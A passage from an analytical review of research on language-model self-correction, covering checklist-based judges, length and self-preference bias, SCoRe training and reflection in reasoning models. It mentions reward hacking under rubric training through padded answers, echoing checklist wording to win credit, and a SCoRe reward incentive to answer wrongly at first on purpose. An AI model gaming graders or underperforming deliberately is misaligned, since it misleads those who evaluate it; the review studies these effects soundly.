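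That is probably part of the explanation, but some checklist items also contain part of the solution. In one biology problem, the model has to pick the three correct descriptions out of eight. One checklist item is whether the response lists only the correct ones, "(i.e., 1, 4, and 8)". A model that sees this item can copy the answer. An item for another problem includes the faster of two methods for reading a character, along with its running time.

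A stronger test would put the same checklist in the first prompt, as Huang and colleagues did with the missing instruction in the constrained-writing task. If a single pass then scored about 75%, the gain would come from the extra information and not from revision.

### Whether a checklist resists rewording and length

Rewording an answer should be less likely to raise a score based on a checklist of specific facts than one based on overall preference, because a paraphrase adds no facts. But style can still affect some RefineBench items. One is whether the response used several passages "logically, analytically, and comprehensively" to explain a phenomenon, and a smoother version of the same argument might meet that criterion when the original did not.

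Guided revisions also benefit from feedback that uses nearly the same words as the checklist item. A model can repeat those words in its answer and make a "Yes" more likely without improving the argument much.

A longer answer is more likely to include what a checklist item requires. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested this by asking DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, normal or detailed answers to 406 clinical questions. Median length rose from about 500 characters for concise answers to 1,900 for detailed ones with DeepSeek, and from about 820 to 2,520 with Qwen. Both models' scores rose with length. A revision can therefore gain points because the model wrote more, even if it found no error in its draft. The result doesn't show that the grader rewarded padding, since the detailed answers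 may have contained more correct information.

The type of checklist item also matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a model during training that rewarded it for satisfying checklists, and the model's answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers satisfied more of the items that required something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with whether answers satisfied items that required something to be absent. Most RefineBench items require something to be present, so a revision can add false statements without losing many points.

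Longer answers can also be better answers. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six model configurations answer 24 open-ended exam questions and grade one another's answers. Among answers to the same question, length and score had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7. Comparisons between writers showed no sign that graders rewarded length itself, so Lin attributed the correlation to longer answers being more complete.

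In Lin's study, the graders usually had an official answer to compare with. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping that answer made no measurable difference on 12 of the questions. Removing the answer too raised scores by 7.4% of full marks and made the graders agree much less. RefineBench's judge has a checklist but no reference answer, a combination Lin didn't test. The checklist's detailed items may supply much of the information that a reference answer would.

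Studies of other judges disagree about how serious length bias is:

- *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, a set of conversations. It describes this as far smaller than the effects in studies from around 2023, but cautions against assuming the same for other tasks.
- *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some judges, including Llama, clearly preferred padded answers, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44. Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral.

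The two studies measured bias differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Researchers would do better to test the judge they are using than to assume a general correction for length.

### Checking the judge

The GPT-4.1 judge agreed with human experts on 90 of 100 sampled RefineBench verdicts. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from about 83% to 94%. Even small error rates matter because an answer passes only if the judge marks every checklist item as satisfied. If the judge wrongly rejected 10% of satisfied items at random, a flawless answer to a question with ten items would pass only 35% of the time.

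The guided results suggest that wrongful rejections were much rarer. Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from 18.7% to 81.7% after one guided revision, so at least three quarters of its failed answers must have passed at the next attempt. The judge's errors may therefore lean towards crediting answers with checklist items they missed. Such errors would inflate scores, and would also inflate the gain if polished wording made them more common.

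Lin ran a simple test of the graders by giving them an empty answer sheet and a sheet with the official answers. The empty sheet scored zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. This test shows whether the scale works at all, but it can't detect whether the graders slightly prefer smoother prose.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software that tests for that more directly. It makes versions of an answer that should keep the same score (paraphrased, longer, shorter or differently spaced) and versions that should get a different one. Judges were generally more reliable when they gave yes-or-no verdicts than when they marked student essays from 1 to 6. On the essays, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to only four of ten paraphrases. The exact rate is very uncertain with so small a sample, but the overall pattern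 supports RefineBench's choice of yes-or-no items.

### Models that favour their own wording

Refinement has another problem when the model judges its own revisions. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models translate sentences, then criticise and revise the translations for up to ten rounds. The models scored each translation from −25 to 0 (no errors). The researchers compared these scores with BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation, and had a graduate student check a sample.

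GPT-4 and Gemini rated their translations higher and higher, while the measured quality stayed about the same. Compared with the student's scores, GPT-4 overrated its first translations by an average of 8.1 points and its tenth revisions by 14.6. Gemini's overrating grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points.

GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer are. It reversed the meaning, writing that four rats without diabetes had developed it. Over two revisions, it changed "he added" to "he clarified" and then to "he elaborated", but didn't correct the error. The human score went from −11 to −12 and back to −11, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to 0.

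Xu and colleagues interpret the growing gap as an increasing bias towards the model's own output. Their procedure would have widened the gap anyway, because it accepted a revision only if the model gave it a higher score. Even a judge that makes only random errors will sometimes overrate a revision, and this rule keeps the overrated ones. Self-Refine's acronym task has the same weakness, since it selects the version that the model scored highest in its own feedback.

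Another of their experiments avoids this selection. They took 100 translations from a separate system and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase them without trying to improve them. All three overrated the translations more after paraphrasing. This is better evidence that models favour their own style, but it isn't conclusive, because measured quality fell after the paraphrase and BLEURT may penalise a good paraphrase for being less like the reference.

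The revisions did become more fluent and easier to understand, according to another automatic measure. This helps readers, but it doesn't correct mistranslations. When the models instead received feedback from a system with access to the reference translation, translation quality rose.

Specific criteria reduce this bias but don't remove it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used checklists whose items a program could verify. On programming tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed item in its own output as in that of unrelated models. The ratio is so high partly because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective items, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. Using a panel of different judges reduced the bias.

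Pombal and colleagues also found that items that penalise unwanted content were more vulnerable to self-preference on HealthBench. The same items seemed to resist length bias, so adding more of them may reduce length bias but increase self-preference. Using a judge from a different model family is a sensible precaution. A constant bias towards a model's output would largely cancel out when comparing its draft with its revision, but a bias that grows with each rewrite would distort the comparison.

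### Measuring changes in substance

An experiment on open-ended answers can record several things besides the overall score:

- The share of revisions that change the content. Researchers can split each version into separate claims, match them, and count the revisions in which at least one claim differs.
- The number of claims added and removed, with a check of whether each one is correct. A revision that adds three true statements and two false ones has not simply become more complete.
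- Items repaired and items broken, in addition to the pass rate, since DeepSeek-R1's pass rate concealed a large loss.
- Preferences from judges who don't know which version is the revision and see the two in random order. Pombal and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties.
- Scores at a controlled length, for example by giving the draft and the revision the same word limit.

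Adjusting scores for length afterwards is less reliable. Zhao and colleagues also report a score per 2,000 characters, but this can reward leaving things out. An answer half as long that earns 60% as many points would score 20% higher on that measure.

The most direct control is a paraphrase-only arm, in which the same model rewrites the same first drafts with an instruction to change the wording and keep the content. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) studied repeated rewriting with such an instruction, which told the model to preserve all claims, methods, results and numbers. The paraphrases should be about as long as the real revisions. Unlike a sham critique, which leaves the model free to change its answer, this control holds the content fixed, so its measured gain should be zero. Someone still has to check that the paraphrases kept the content, because models don't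 always follow the instruction.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with a ten-item checklist, and its drafts satisfy 620 of the 1,000 items. It then writes two new versions of each draft, one paraphrased and one refined. A blind judge compares each new version with its draft.

| Version | Preferred to the draft | Items repaired | Items broken | Items satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 60% | 0 | 0 | 620 |
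| Refinement | 68% | 45 | 15 | 650 |

The paraphrase wins 60 comparisons to 40, although no checklist item has changed. Reported the way Self-Refine reports its dialogue result, that would be a 20-point gain from wording alone. The refinement wins 68% of comparisons, which is 18 points above an even split but only 8 above the paraphrase. Its improvement in substance is a net 30 checklist items, or 3 points.

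Even the 60% could be luck, since a judge with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. With 200 questions and a split of 120 to 80, that probability falls to about 0.6%. Having the judge compare the refinement directly with the paraphrase would be better than subtracting 60 from 68, because both versions would then be rewrites.

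## Models trained to revise, and models that revise inside a single pass

Almost all the procedures described so far change only the model's prompts. A developer can also train a model to revise. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind with a method called SCoRe, described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model answers a problem once, then gets a fixed instruction to correct any error and rewrite its solution. Training uses the answer labels, but the model has no access to them at test time, so the second attempt is self-correction in the strict sense.

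### Why copying good revisions fails

The obvious way to teach revision is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce chosen examples. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt MATH problems twice and built two sets of examples from the results. For a method called STaR, they kept only the cases where the model had corrected a wrong answer. For Pair-SFT, they matched wrong answers with separately generated right ones. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right.

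The table shows results on 500 held-out problems. The repair and damage rates are calculated from the paper's figures, which give repaired and broken answers as shares of all problems.

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Net gain (points) | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Untrained, Self-Refine prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% | −1.0 | 6.8% | 8.0% |
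| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 | 14.5% | 2.3% |

STaR's training examples always ended in a changed answer, so the model didn't learn when to leave an answer alone and kept changing right answers to wrong ones. Adding examples in which a right answer stays right solved this problem but halved the rate at which the model corrected wrong answers. With Pair-SFT, the same addition stopped the model from either correcting wrong answers or changing right answers to wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then barely edit it.

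The other problem is that the examples contain the untrained model's errors, and fine-tuning changes which errors the model makes. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old first attempts and worse at correcting its own new ones. A similar gap appeared in programming. On a set of faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, Pair-SFT repaired 59.8%, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. When each model revised its own HumanEval programs, Pair-SFT lost 1.8 points and SCoRe gained 12.2.

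### The two training stages

Reinforcement learning avoids stale examples because the model generates new attempts throughout training and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earn a reward. But rewarding a right second attempt isn't enough to teach correction, because on the training problems a model can earn that reward either by correcting its first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. When Kumar and colleagues tried ordinary reinforcement learning, both attempts improved but the gap between them didn't grow.

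SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, it rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model if its first attempts drift away from those of the untrained model. This forces any improvement to come from the revision. In the second stage, it rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress between them:

second-attempt reward = r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α was 10. The rewards below leave out a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

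| First answer | Second answer | Reward for first attempt | Reward for second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 |

Both stages seem to matter. The net gain fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage, and to 2.6 without the bonus. Training on stored first attempts instead of fresh ones cut it to 0.2. Some of these differences amount to only about ten questions, and each probably rests on one training run, but the last result fits the evidence about stale errors.

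SCoRe repaired 29 answers and broke 7, a split that chance would produce about 0.03% of the time, so its gain is unlikely to be luck. The paper's headline improvement of 15.6 points is the difference between the untrained model's loss of 11.2 points and SCoRe's gain of 4.4, and 14.4 of those points come from breaking fewer right answers. A good part of the improvement was available without training, since Self-Refine's prompts alone reduced the untrained model's loss to 1.0 point. The standard instruction includes the suggestion that there might be an error "because of lack of understanding of the question", and similar wording made other models abandon right answers.

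### A larger gain from a worse first attempt

Once training can change the first attempt, the net gain becomes a poor measure of quality, because a model can raise it by giving a bad answer first and a good one second. The table of rewards shows how strong this incentive could be. A wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11 in total, while two right answers earn 2. Kumar and colleagues removed the direct incentive by crediting each attempt only with its own reward, so a deliberately wrong first answer loses a point and gets no credit for the later improvement.

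Even without any such strategy, the model that gains more from revision can be the less accurate one. Kumar and colleagues also trained Gemma 2, a small open model with 2 billion parameters, to make three attempts at each MATH problem. After the first stage of training, its accuracy rose from 16.6% on the first attempt to 23.2% on the third, a gain of 6.6 points. After the second stage, it rose from 23.0% to 24.0%. The finished model gains less than a sixth as much but is more accurate at every attempt, and its first answers are about as accurate as the earlier version's third.

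On HumanEval, the effect was small and in the opposite direction. SCoRe's net gain was 15 problems larger than the untrained model's, but only 13 of those came from better final programs. The other two came from a drop in first-attempt accuracy, from 53.7% to 52.4%.

The final answers should therefore be compared with those of a model that had the same amount of training to answer once. Kumar and colleagues trained such a model on MATH, and it scored 61.8% on the single attempt it was trained to make, against 64.4% for SCoRe's second attempt. Ordinary one-attempt training thus accounts for 9.2 of the 11.8 points between the untrained model's first answer and SCoRe's revised one. The remaining 2.6 points amount to 13 questions, a difference that would be statistically significant only if there were fewer than about 44 questions, out of 500, that one model got right and the other got wrong.

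The researchers say they tried to give every method the same number of samples and training updates, so training compute was roughly equal. SCoRe used more compute to answer, however, because it had to generate two full solutions and process the problem a second time.

A separate test combined SCoRe with voting and compared methods at 32 solutions per problem. Voting over 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using 16 answers, each revised once, raised it by 10.5. This is good evidence that the trained model's revisions improve accuracy more than extra samples from the same model, although counting solutions leaves out the tokens used to reread drafts. The test did not include the one-attempt model with 32 samples and a vote. That model started 1.8 points ahead of SCoRe's first attempts, and if it kept that lead under voting, the advantage of revision would shrink from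 3.1 points to 1.3.

SCoRe also suits short solutions better than long ones. When Jeon and colleagues applied it to three open reasoning models from 2025, the first attempt left almost no room for a second within the 8,192-token limit. They had to double the limit, and SCoRe then averaged 52.3%, compared with 55.3% for Reflexion without training.

### Models that review their work as they go

Kumar and colleagues noticed that their trained model sometimes corrected itself mid-attempt, before being asked to. Reasoning models do this routinely. Developers train them, usually with reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before the final answer, where they often check a result, abandon an approach or start again. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in roughly 21–55% of responses from reasoning models, compared with 3–15% for similar models without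 this training. A single pass from a reasoning model is still one call with one answer, but it may include revision.

When a model has already reviewed its work several times before giving its "first draft", a before-and-after comparison measures only the effect of further review. A small gain may mean that the earlier reviews already made most of the improvements that reviewing can produce, so it doesn't show that reviewing is useless.

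### CorrectBench and its reasoning models

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, tested self-correction on CorrectBench, which takes about 100 questions from each of seven existing benchmarks. They concluded that reasoning models gain little from added refinement and take a long time over it.

Tie and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-R1, the best-known reasoning model in their study, improves consistently through refinement, but their results tables only report its scores without refinement. The finding is based on DeepSeek-V3, the model they name in their published abstract. V3 is a general model whose developers trained it partly on R1's reasoning, and it doesn't normally write a long chain of thought before answering.

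The table shows how four methods that use no outside tools changed V3's accuracy, in points. RCI is the method of Kim and colleagues. In CoVe, the model writes questions to check its answer, answers them, and then revises.

| Benchmark | V3 alone | RCI | CoVe | Self-Refine | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 89.3% | −4.7 | −0.6 | +3.1 | −14.1 |
| CommonSenseQA | 83.4% | −9.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 | −6.3 |
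| AQuA (quantitative problems) | 74.8% | −4.9 | +5.9 | +11.2 | −7.0 |
| GSM8K | 95.1% | +0.2 | −0.3 | +4.0 | −25.2 |
| MATH | 85.0% | +1.1 | −12.3 | −0.2 | −20.6 |
| GPQA | 31.4% | −4.1 | +20.8 | +19.8 | −1.9 |

Scores fell by about 2 points on average across all these cells, but the results varied widely by method. Self-Refine gained an average of 6.2 points, while Reflexion lost 12.5. More than half of Self-Refine's gain came from GPQA, where the starting scores look wrong. Guessing among GPQA's four options would score 25%, yet Qwen2.5-72B started at 9.9%. Either the prompts omitted the options or the grader failed to parse many answers. If the grader was at fault, refinement could have raised scores just by making answers easier to parse.

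QwQ-32B is the only model in the refinement experiments that writes long reasoning, and its score without refinement also looks too low. It scored 63.4% on GSM8K, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.6%. Self-Refine then raised QwQ-32B's score by 20 points. A length limit that cut off its responses, or scoring that misread its answers, would explain these figures better than self-correction.

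Tie and colleagues measured token use on 150 MATH problems. A plain answer took 791 tokens on average, while RCI, CoVe and Reflexion without tools took between 1,460 and 2,019, or about two to two and a half times as many. The token table leaves out Self-Refine, and its figures aren't specific to a reasoning model. It is also hard to reconcile with the main results, because Reflexion without tools gained 4.3 points on MATH in the table but lost 10.1 in the main results. V3 took notably longer to respond than Llama-3.1-70B or GPT-4o, and refinement generally added to response times. But the researchers measured response times through online services, so the times also depend on how busy the servers were.

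CorrectBench therefore gives no measurement of what refinement adds to R1, and only a mixed picture for V3.

### How often later reflection changes the first answer

A more direct approach is to examine the chain of thought. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five maths benchmarks. The models ranged from 7 to 685 billion parameters and included DeepSeek-R1. Another language model marked every line where the reasoning reached a possible final answer, and a separate program graded each of these answers. Human checkers reviewed a sample of 426 marked answers and judged 94% to be correctly identified.

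Kang and colleagues define a reflection as the text between one answer and the next. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These percentages are shares of reflections, not of questions. If a model corrects its answer once and then confirms it nine times, 90% of its reflections are confirmations, even though the one correction determined the result.

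Accuracy is a better measure. It rose by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points between the first answer in the reasoning and the final one, depending on the model. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens.

To see what would happen without the text that follows a first answer, researchers trained a small detector to recognise when Qwen3-8B had written one, and stopped the reasoning there.

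| Benchmark | Full reasoning | Stopped at first answer | Tokens, full | Tokens, stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 18,962 | 13,517 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.0% | 22,998 | 17,664 |
| AMC | 93.0% | 90.0% | 13,279 | 8,432 |
| MATH-500 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 5,755 | 2,912 |
| OlympiadBench | 80.2% | 76.9% | 14,633 | 10,479 |
| Average | 84.7% | 80.9% | 15,125 | 10,601 |

Stopping early reduced token use by 29.9% and accuracy by 3.8 points. That drop is large given how few errors the model makes, though Kang and colleagues call it modest. On MATH-500, the share of wrong answers more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. The average drop is also slightly larger than the biggest gain from reflection in their earlier analysis, so the detector may sometimes have stopped the model before it had reached an answer.

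The value of the extra tokens depends on what else they could be used for. At these average lengths, ten shortened solutions use about as many tokens as seven full ones, so a fair test would compare a vote among the ten with a vote among the seven. Kang and colleagues compared only single solutions.

The study's definition also leaves out any correction made before the first answer. If a model notices a mistake halfway through the algebra and redoes the step, the improvement counts towards its first try. The study therefore shows that rechecking a finished answer adds little, but it doesn't show that reasoning models can't correct themselves.

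The results of the training experiments are consistent with SCoRe's one-attempt comparison. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on solutions cut off after one to six answers, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Models trained on solutions with six answers scored 4.05 points higher than models trained on solutions with one, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on a 7B model, improving its first answers by 7.7 points and the gain from later reflection by 0.1. Adding more examples of successful corrections to the training data didn't make the models better at correcting themselves. STaR had similarly failed to improve self-correction in Gemini.

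### Finding the point at which to cut

Cutting the reasoning requires a rule for locating the first answer, and the rule affects the result. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) looks for the earliest passage that contains the model's final answer. This rule works for measuring how much text follows, but it can't detect when the model changes its answer, because it ignores any earlier answer that differs from the final one.

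Another technique is to interrupt the model at many points and make it answer, as *Concise-9B* (2026) does with a short cue. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) does this after every step. On AIME 2025, Qwen3 scored 58.3% when it finished normally, but would have scored 91.7% if it had stopped at the first point where its forced answer was right. That would mean the model had the right answer and lost it on a third of the problems.

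But only someone with the answer key could stop there. The label-guided experiments of 2023 had the same flaw, but this procedure gives the model more chances to reach the right answer, since Qwen3's solutions averaged over 370 steps and each step allowed another guess. A forced answer may also be a guess that the model wouldn't have offered unprompted. The advantage disappeared when Caldarella and colleagues used a stopping rule that needs no labels, in tests on models that also read images. Stopping once the answer had stayed the same for five steps lowered average accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%, and stopping after two lowered it to 63.2%.

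To measure the value of later reflection, researchers should cut the model's output at the first answer it states by itself, right or wrong, and they should set this rule before anyone grades the answers.

### Equal thinking allowances

A fair test on a reasoning model needs at least three procedures: a pass cut off at its first answer, a full pass, and a full pass followed by a separate review. Comparing the first two measures the effect of any reflection after the first answer within the pass, and comparing the last two measures the effect of the separate review.

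The comparison has to count every reasoning token for all three. Some commercial services hide the reasoning or show only a summary, so the visible answer can be a small fraction of what the model wrote. Counting only visible text would leave out the tokens used in a long internal review, so researchers have to use the provider's token records.

The single pass also needs the same total allowance of thinking tokens as the procedure with the review. If a draft, a critique and a revision may each use 8,000, the single pass should be allowed 24,000. The allowance alone can make a large difference. *Sanzaru* (2026), a test in which teams of models have to coordinate with limited communication, ran Qwen-3.8-Flash with different allowances. The model succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with up to 4,096 thinking tokens, and 59.7% with no cap.

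Raising a token limit doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In *ReasonLab* (2026), models used only 7% to 20% of a medium thinking budget on multiple-choice questions, and an eightfold increase in the budget added between 0.5 and 2.1 points. Asking for a certain length in the prompt is no more reliable. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Studies should therefore report how many tokens each procedure used as well as the limit. If a single pass stops early, researchers can use the remaining tokens to sample more answers and take a vote, or they can make the model continue past its natural stopping point, a technique called budget forcing.

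How researchers set a model's thinking allowance matters too. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) points out that switching thinking on or off, or choosing an effort level, can also change the hidden instructions around the question. A token cap changes only the length of the thinking, so it gives a cleaner comparison.

No published study appears to have run such a test on the leading models released in the second half of 2026. Jeon and colleagues' October 2026 paper covers open models from 2025, and the *Sanzaru* experiment varied thinking without adding a review. The nearest evidence is the small maths comparison on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash described earlier, in which one round of revision did about as well as two independent samples at about the same price.

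## Choice of tasks and held-out questions: a 2026 study that found gains

Kamoi and colleagues made one exception to their negative conclusion about self-correction, for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (June 2026) looked for gains on such tasks. They chose tasks where they expected revision to help, and had five models revise their own answers once, at temperature zero and without tools or answer labels.

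The study's clearest test was Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. Each problem lists clauses such as "x1 is true or x4 is false", and the model has to choose a value for every variable so that all the clauses hold. The table shows accuracy on 234 problems, with repair and damage rates calculated from the published figures.

| Model | First draft | After revision | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
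| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 58% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

No model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong. Mistral Large had the highest rate, but it changed 76 answers from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. These gains are among the largest from unaided revision in any study, and they are far too large to be due to chance.

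### Smaller gains on other tasks

The same models gained much less on two other benchmarks. The first, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), has 23 kinds of difficult reasoning task, some with free-form answers and some with multiple choice. The second was a set of 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
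|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH, free answer | +8.6 | +3.2 | +11.7 | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | −1.3 | −0.5 | +3.8 | +5.8 | +1.1 |
| HLE, multiple choice | +3.0 | +2.5 | +6.5 | +7.0 | +1.2 |

On the 400 multiple-choice BBEH questions, Haiku changed 51 answers from wrong to right and 53 from right to wrong. Because only 35% of its drafts were right, it corrected 20% of its wrong answers but spoiled 38% of its right ones. On SAT, it spoiled none of its right answers.

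The BBEH gains may have little to do with error detection. The first prompt for free answers told the model to reply with the exact short string or number, while the revision prompt allowed it to think step by step. Stav and colleagues checked that their revision prompts added no new information about the task, but letting the model reason before answering also gives the revision an advantage.

HLE gives a fairer comparison because both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the evidence there is weaker. DeepSeek corrected 30 wrong answers and changed 17 right ones to wrong, and Flash Lite corrected 31 and also lost 17. Chance would produce splits at least that uneven about 8% and 6% of the time, so the results the paper calls "significant" are so only under a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of harm. The first drafts were also very poor. Haiku scored 11%, which is below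 what guessing would score on questions with up to nine options, and a model that starts below chance can improve by switching answers at random.

The study also included word games. In one of them, Codenames, the model sees three target words and three decoys and gives a one-word clue. A guesser earns a point for each target and loses one for each decoy. Haiku changed about 99% of its clues when asked to review them, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The researchers suggest treating a revision rate that high as a warning that the prompt needs adjusting. But the warning isn't reliable, since Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29.

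### Which tasks gained most

To test their explanation within BBEH, the researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each of the 23 tasks from 1 to 100 on how easy its answers are to verify and on how much reasoning it needs. They then compared the ratings with the average gain across the five models, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning intensity.

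Both correlations are fairly strong, and the tasks' starting accuracy doesn't explain them, because its correlation with the gain was only 0.05. Movie recommendation, which rated low on both scales, lost 4.3 points. But the largest gain, 16.2 points, came on zebra puzzles (logic puzzles solved from a list of clues), which rated 97 for reasoning but only 36 for verifiability.

The unequal prompts could also explain the second correlation. If a model has to answer briefly at first and can reason only when it revises, the tasks that need the most reasoning should gain the most, even if the model never finds an error. The correlations also varied widely between models. For verifiability, they ranged from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.68 for Haiku.

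### Why checking can be easier than solving

One of the study's SAT problems has 19 variables and 40 clauses. There are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, ways to assign the variables, and no known method is fast on every such problem. But checking a proposed assignment takes only one pass through the 40 clauses, and any clause that fails shows where the assignment is wrong. By contrast, someone who doesn't know the answer to a factual question usually can't check a proposed answer either.

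Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured this difference with 37 models and nine kinds of task. They calculated how much accuracy would rise if a model kept producing answers until a checking model accepted one:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and the checker accepts 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 78% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 18 percentage points. If the checker instead accepts 95% of the wrong answers, the gain is zero, even though it still accepts 95% of the right ones.

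Gains were larger on SAT, Sudoku and mathematics than on questions that depend on knowledge. But when models checked their own answers, the gain was small on every task, and more accurate models were more likely to approve their own mistakes. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models leave less for a separate check to find. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

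This seems to conflict with the large SAT gains in the 2026 study. One possible reason is that a filter can only accept or reject an answer, while a model revising an assignment can change the variables in a failed clause. The problems also differed, since Lu and colleagues' SAT formulas had at most eight variables.

A particular model may struggle to check answers to a task even when they are easy to check in principle. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 failed to recognise its own correct graph colourings. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) later found that GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings.

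### The missing sampling comparison

Stav and colleagues left tests of repeated sampling to future work. This omission matters most on SAT, where a short program can check any number of sampled answers with almost no compute. The program checks them against the formula in the question, so it needs no answer labels.

A rough estimate shows how strong this alternative could be. Suppose a model answers each problem twice, independently, and the program keeps an assignment that satisfies the formula. If all the problems were equally hard, the score would be 1 − (1 − first-draft accuracy)².

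| Model | One revision (measured) | Two samples and a program (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92.7% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The estimates are probably too high, because a second sample will succeed less often on the problems that the first got wrong. Still, only Mistral Large clearly improved by more than a second try with a reliable check would explain. A second sample would probably also take less compute than a revision, since the revision prompt makes the model read its draft and check every clause.

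Stechly and colleagues ran this comparison with GPT-4 on 100 problems of each type. A Blocksworld problem requires a sequence of moves that rearranges a stack of blocks, and the "mystery" version disguises the same puzzles with unrelated words. GPT-4 could critique its own answers for up to 15 rounds.

| Task | One answer | Self-critique | Most common of 15 answers | 15 answers and an exact checker |
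|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 6% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 42% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 4% | 9% |

On Blocksworld, self-critique improved on a single answer by 15 points and beat the majority vote by 13. Voting is a weak baseline for problems with many valid solutions, such as those in Blocksworld and SAT, because correct answers needn't agree. A researcher who used only that baseline would have counted the Blocksworld result as a win for self-correction. The exact checker did better than self-critique on all four tasks, but it is also a more reliable judge than GPT-4. To separate the effect of revision from the quality of the checking, a study would also need to have GPT-4 check its own independent samples.

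### The same questions with and without options

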